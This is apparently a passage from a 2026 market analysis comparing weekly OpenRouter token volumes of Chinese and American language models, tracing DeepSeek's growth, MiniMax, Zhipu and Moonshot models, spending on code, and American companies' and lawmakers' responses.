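The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and the latest from 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026).

The last two rows cover ten models, but the November row above them covers nine, which affects the American trend. EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) gives an American total of 13.94 trillion tokens for 23 to 29 November, down 27% in a week, while 刘's *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (2026) gives 18.27 trillion, down 5%. The lower total exactly equals the combined tokens of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so it leaves out the American model in tenth place.

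DeepSeek accounts for most of the Chinese total. Its V4.1 Flash 1017, an October update, processed 33.6 trillion tokens in the week to 25 October, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A month later it reached 100 trillion, the most any model had processed in a week, then fell to 85.9 trillion. Together with the earlier V4.1 Flash, it processed 42% of the platform's tokens in the latest week. Without these two models, the Chinese models on the list would still have led, with about 36 trillion tokens to 21 trillion. In February, the Chinese total would have been behind without M2.5.

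Low prices probably still matter, but DeepSeek's use has grown despite a price increase. Chu reports that the company significantly raised API prices for its latest flagship models in mid-August. V4.1 Flash was first in early October with 41 trillion tokens, up 60% in a week. This is only weak evidence that customers would accept higher prices, because the increase may not have applied to the cheaper Flash models.

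American developers are still slightly ahead by number of requests. 央广网 reports that the four leading American developers received 46.9% of text requests and the four leading Chinese developers 43.9%. DeepSeek had 30.6% of the requests but at least 42% of the tokens, so its average request was at least 1.4 times as long as the platform's average. Long requests from agents would explain this difference.

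Requests have also become much longer across the platform. OpenRouter handled 8.16 billion text requests in the latest week, averaging about 29,000 tokens each. A year earlier, it handled about 1.1 billion, averaging roughly 5,600 tokens. The number of requests grew about sevenfold and their average length about fivefold, which together account for the 38-fold growth in tokens.

American models also still lead in spending, at least on programming. Writing code made up 16.2% of all spending on OpenRouter in mid-November, according to *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the spending on code, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 received only 5.2%, although it processed far more tokens across the platform than any other model.

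### What became of the four February models?

All four developers replaced their February models, with very different results:

| Developer | February model | Tokens, week shown on 22 February (trillions) | November model | Tokens, 16 to 22 November (trillions) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | M2.5 | 2.83 | M3.1 Flash | 4.29 | 1.5-fold |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 1.10 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 | About 4-fold |
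| Zhipu AI | GLM-5 | 0.950 | GLM 5.3 Flash | 12.2 | 13-fold |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 0.742 | V4.1 Flash, both versions | 80.4 | 108-fold |

The Kimi figure is an estimate. Yicai Global counted six Chinese models in the top nine that week, and subtracting the five known figures from the six models' total leaves 4.07 trillion tokens for the sixth. That model was probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it ranked eighth the following week.

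OpenRouter's total volume grew 15- to 17-fold over the same period. Of the models in the table, only DeepSeek's grew faster than the platform. MiniMax had the largest share in February and lost the most. M2.5 had more than a fifth of the platform's tokens in its best weeks, but M3.1 Flash had 2%.

MiniMax kept returning to the top of the ranking but didn't stay there. M2.5 was still sixth in mid-April, and M3 reached the top three in June. M3 fell to eleventh in early August, but its free version was sixth a month later. M3.1 Flash came out in October and processed more than five times as many tokens in the week to 22 November as in the week before.

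Kimi K2.5 and the original GLM-5 had left the top nine by the week of 16 March, though GLM-5 Turbo, a faster version, was already sixth that week. Zhipu's most successful GLM model was the inexpensive GLM 5.3 Flash, which reached 16.3 trillion weekly tokens in late September and was third in the latest ranking. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, has models that process fewer tokens but rank higher on spending and quality. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, in eleventh place and 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

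DeepSeek V3.2 was the only February model used more in April than in February. It ranked second in the week of the reversal, more than four months after its release.

### How American companies and lawmakers responded

Some American companies built on Chinese models. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released its Composer 2 model in March, and users soon noticed that it was based on Kimi K2.5. Lv reports that Cursor admitted this and said it should have mentioned Kimi at the start. Use of Composer inside Cursor would not count towards Kimi's total on OpenRouter.

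OpenAI competed on price. It discounted GPT-5.6 Luna heavily in the summer, and in early August the model entered a top five that had been all Chinese. By 6 September it was second with 12.9 trillion tokens. OpenAI's cheap models have stayed near the top since then. However, the American total for listed models was about the same in early December as in mid-September, while the Chinese total more than doubled.

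Other companies released open models or software. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes three examples from July. Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model that customers can adapt. Nvidia was expanding its Nemotron series, which it hopes will increase demand for its chips. SpaceXAI published the code of Grok Build, the software behind its programming agent, but not a model. Of these, only a free version of Nemotron appeared in OpenRouter's top ten for the week to 6 September.

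Sinolytics reports that American lawmakers opened a review around the time of the free offers for Hy3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, but doesn't describe its scope or outcome. If the review led to any restrictions, they had not stopped the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter by late November. Sinolytics also reports an allegation by China's industry ministry that Anthropic's Claude Code contained a "backdoor".
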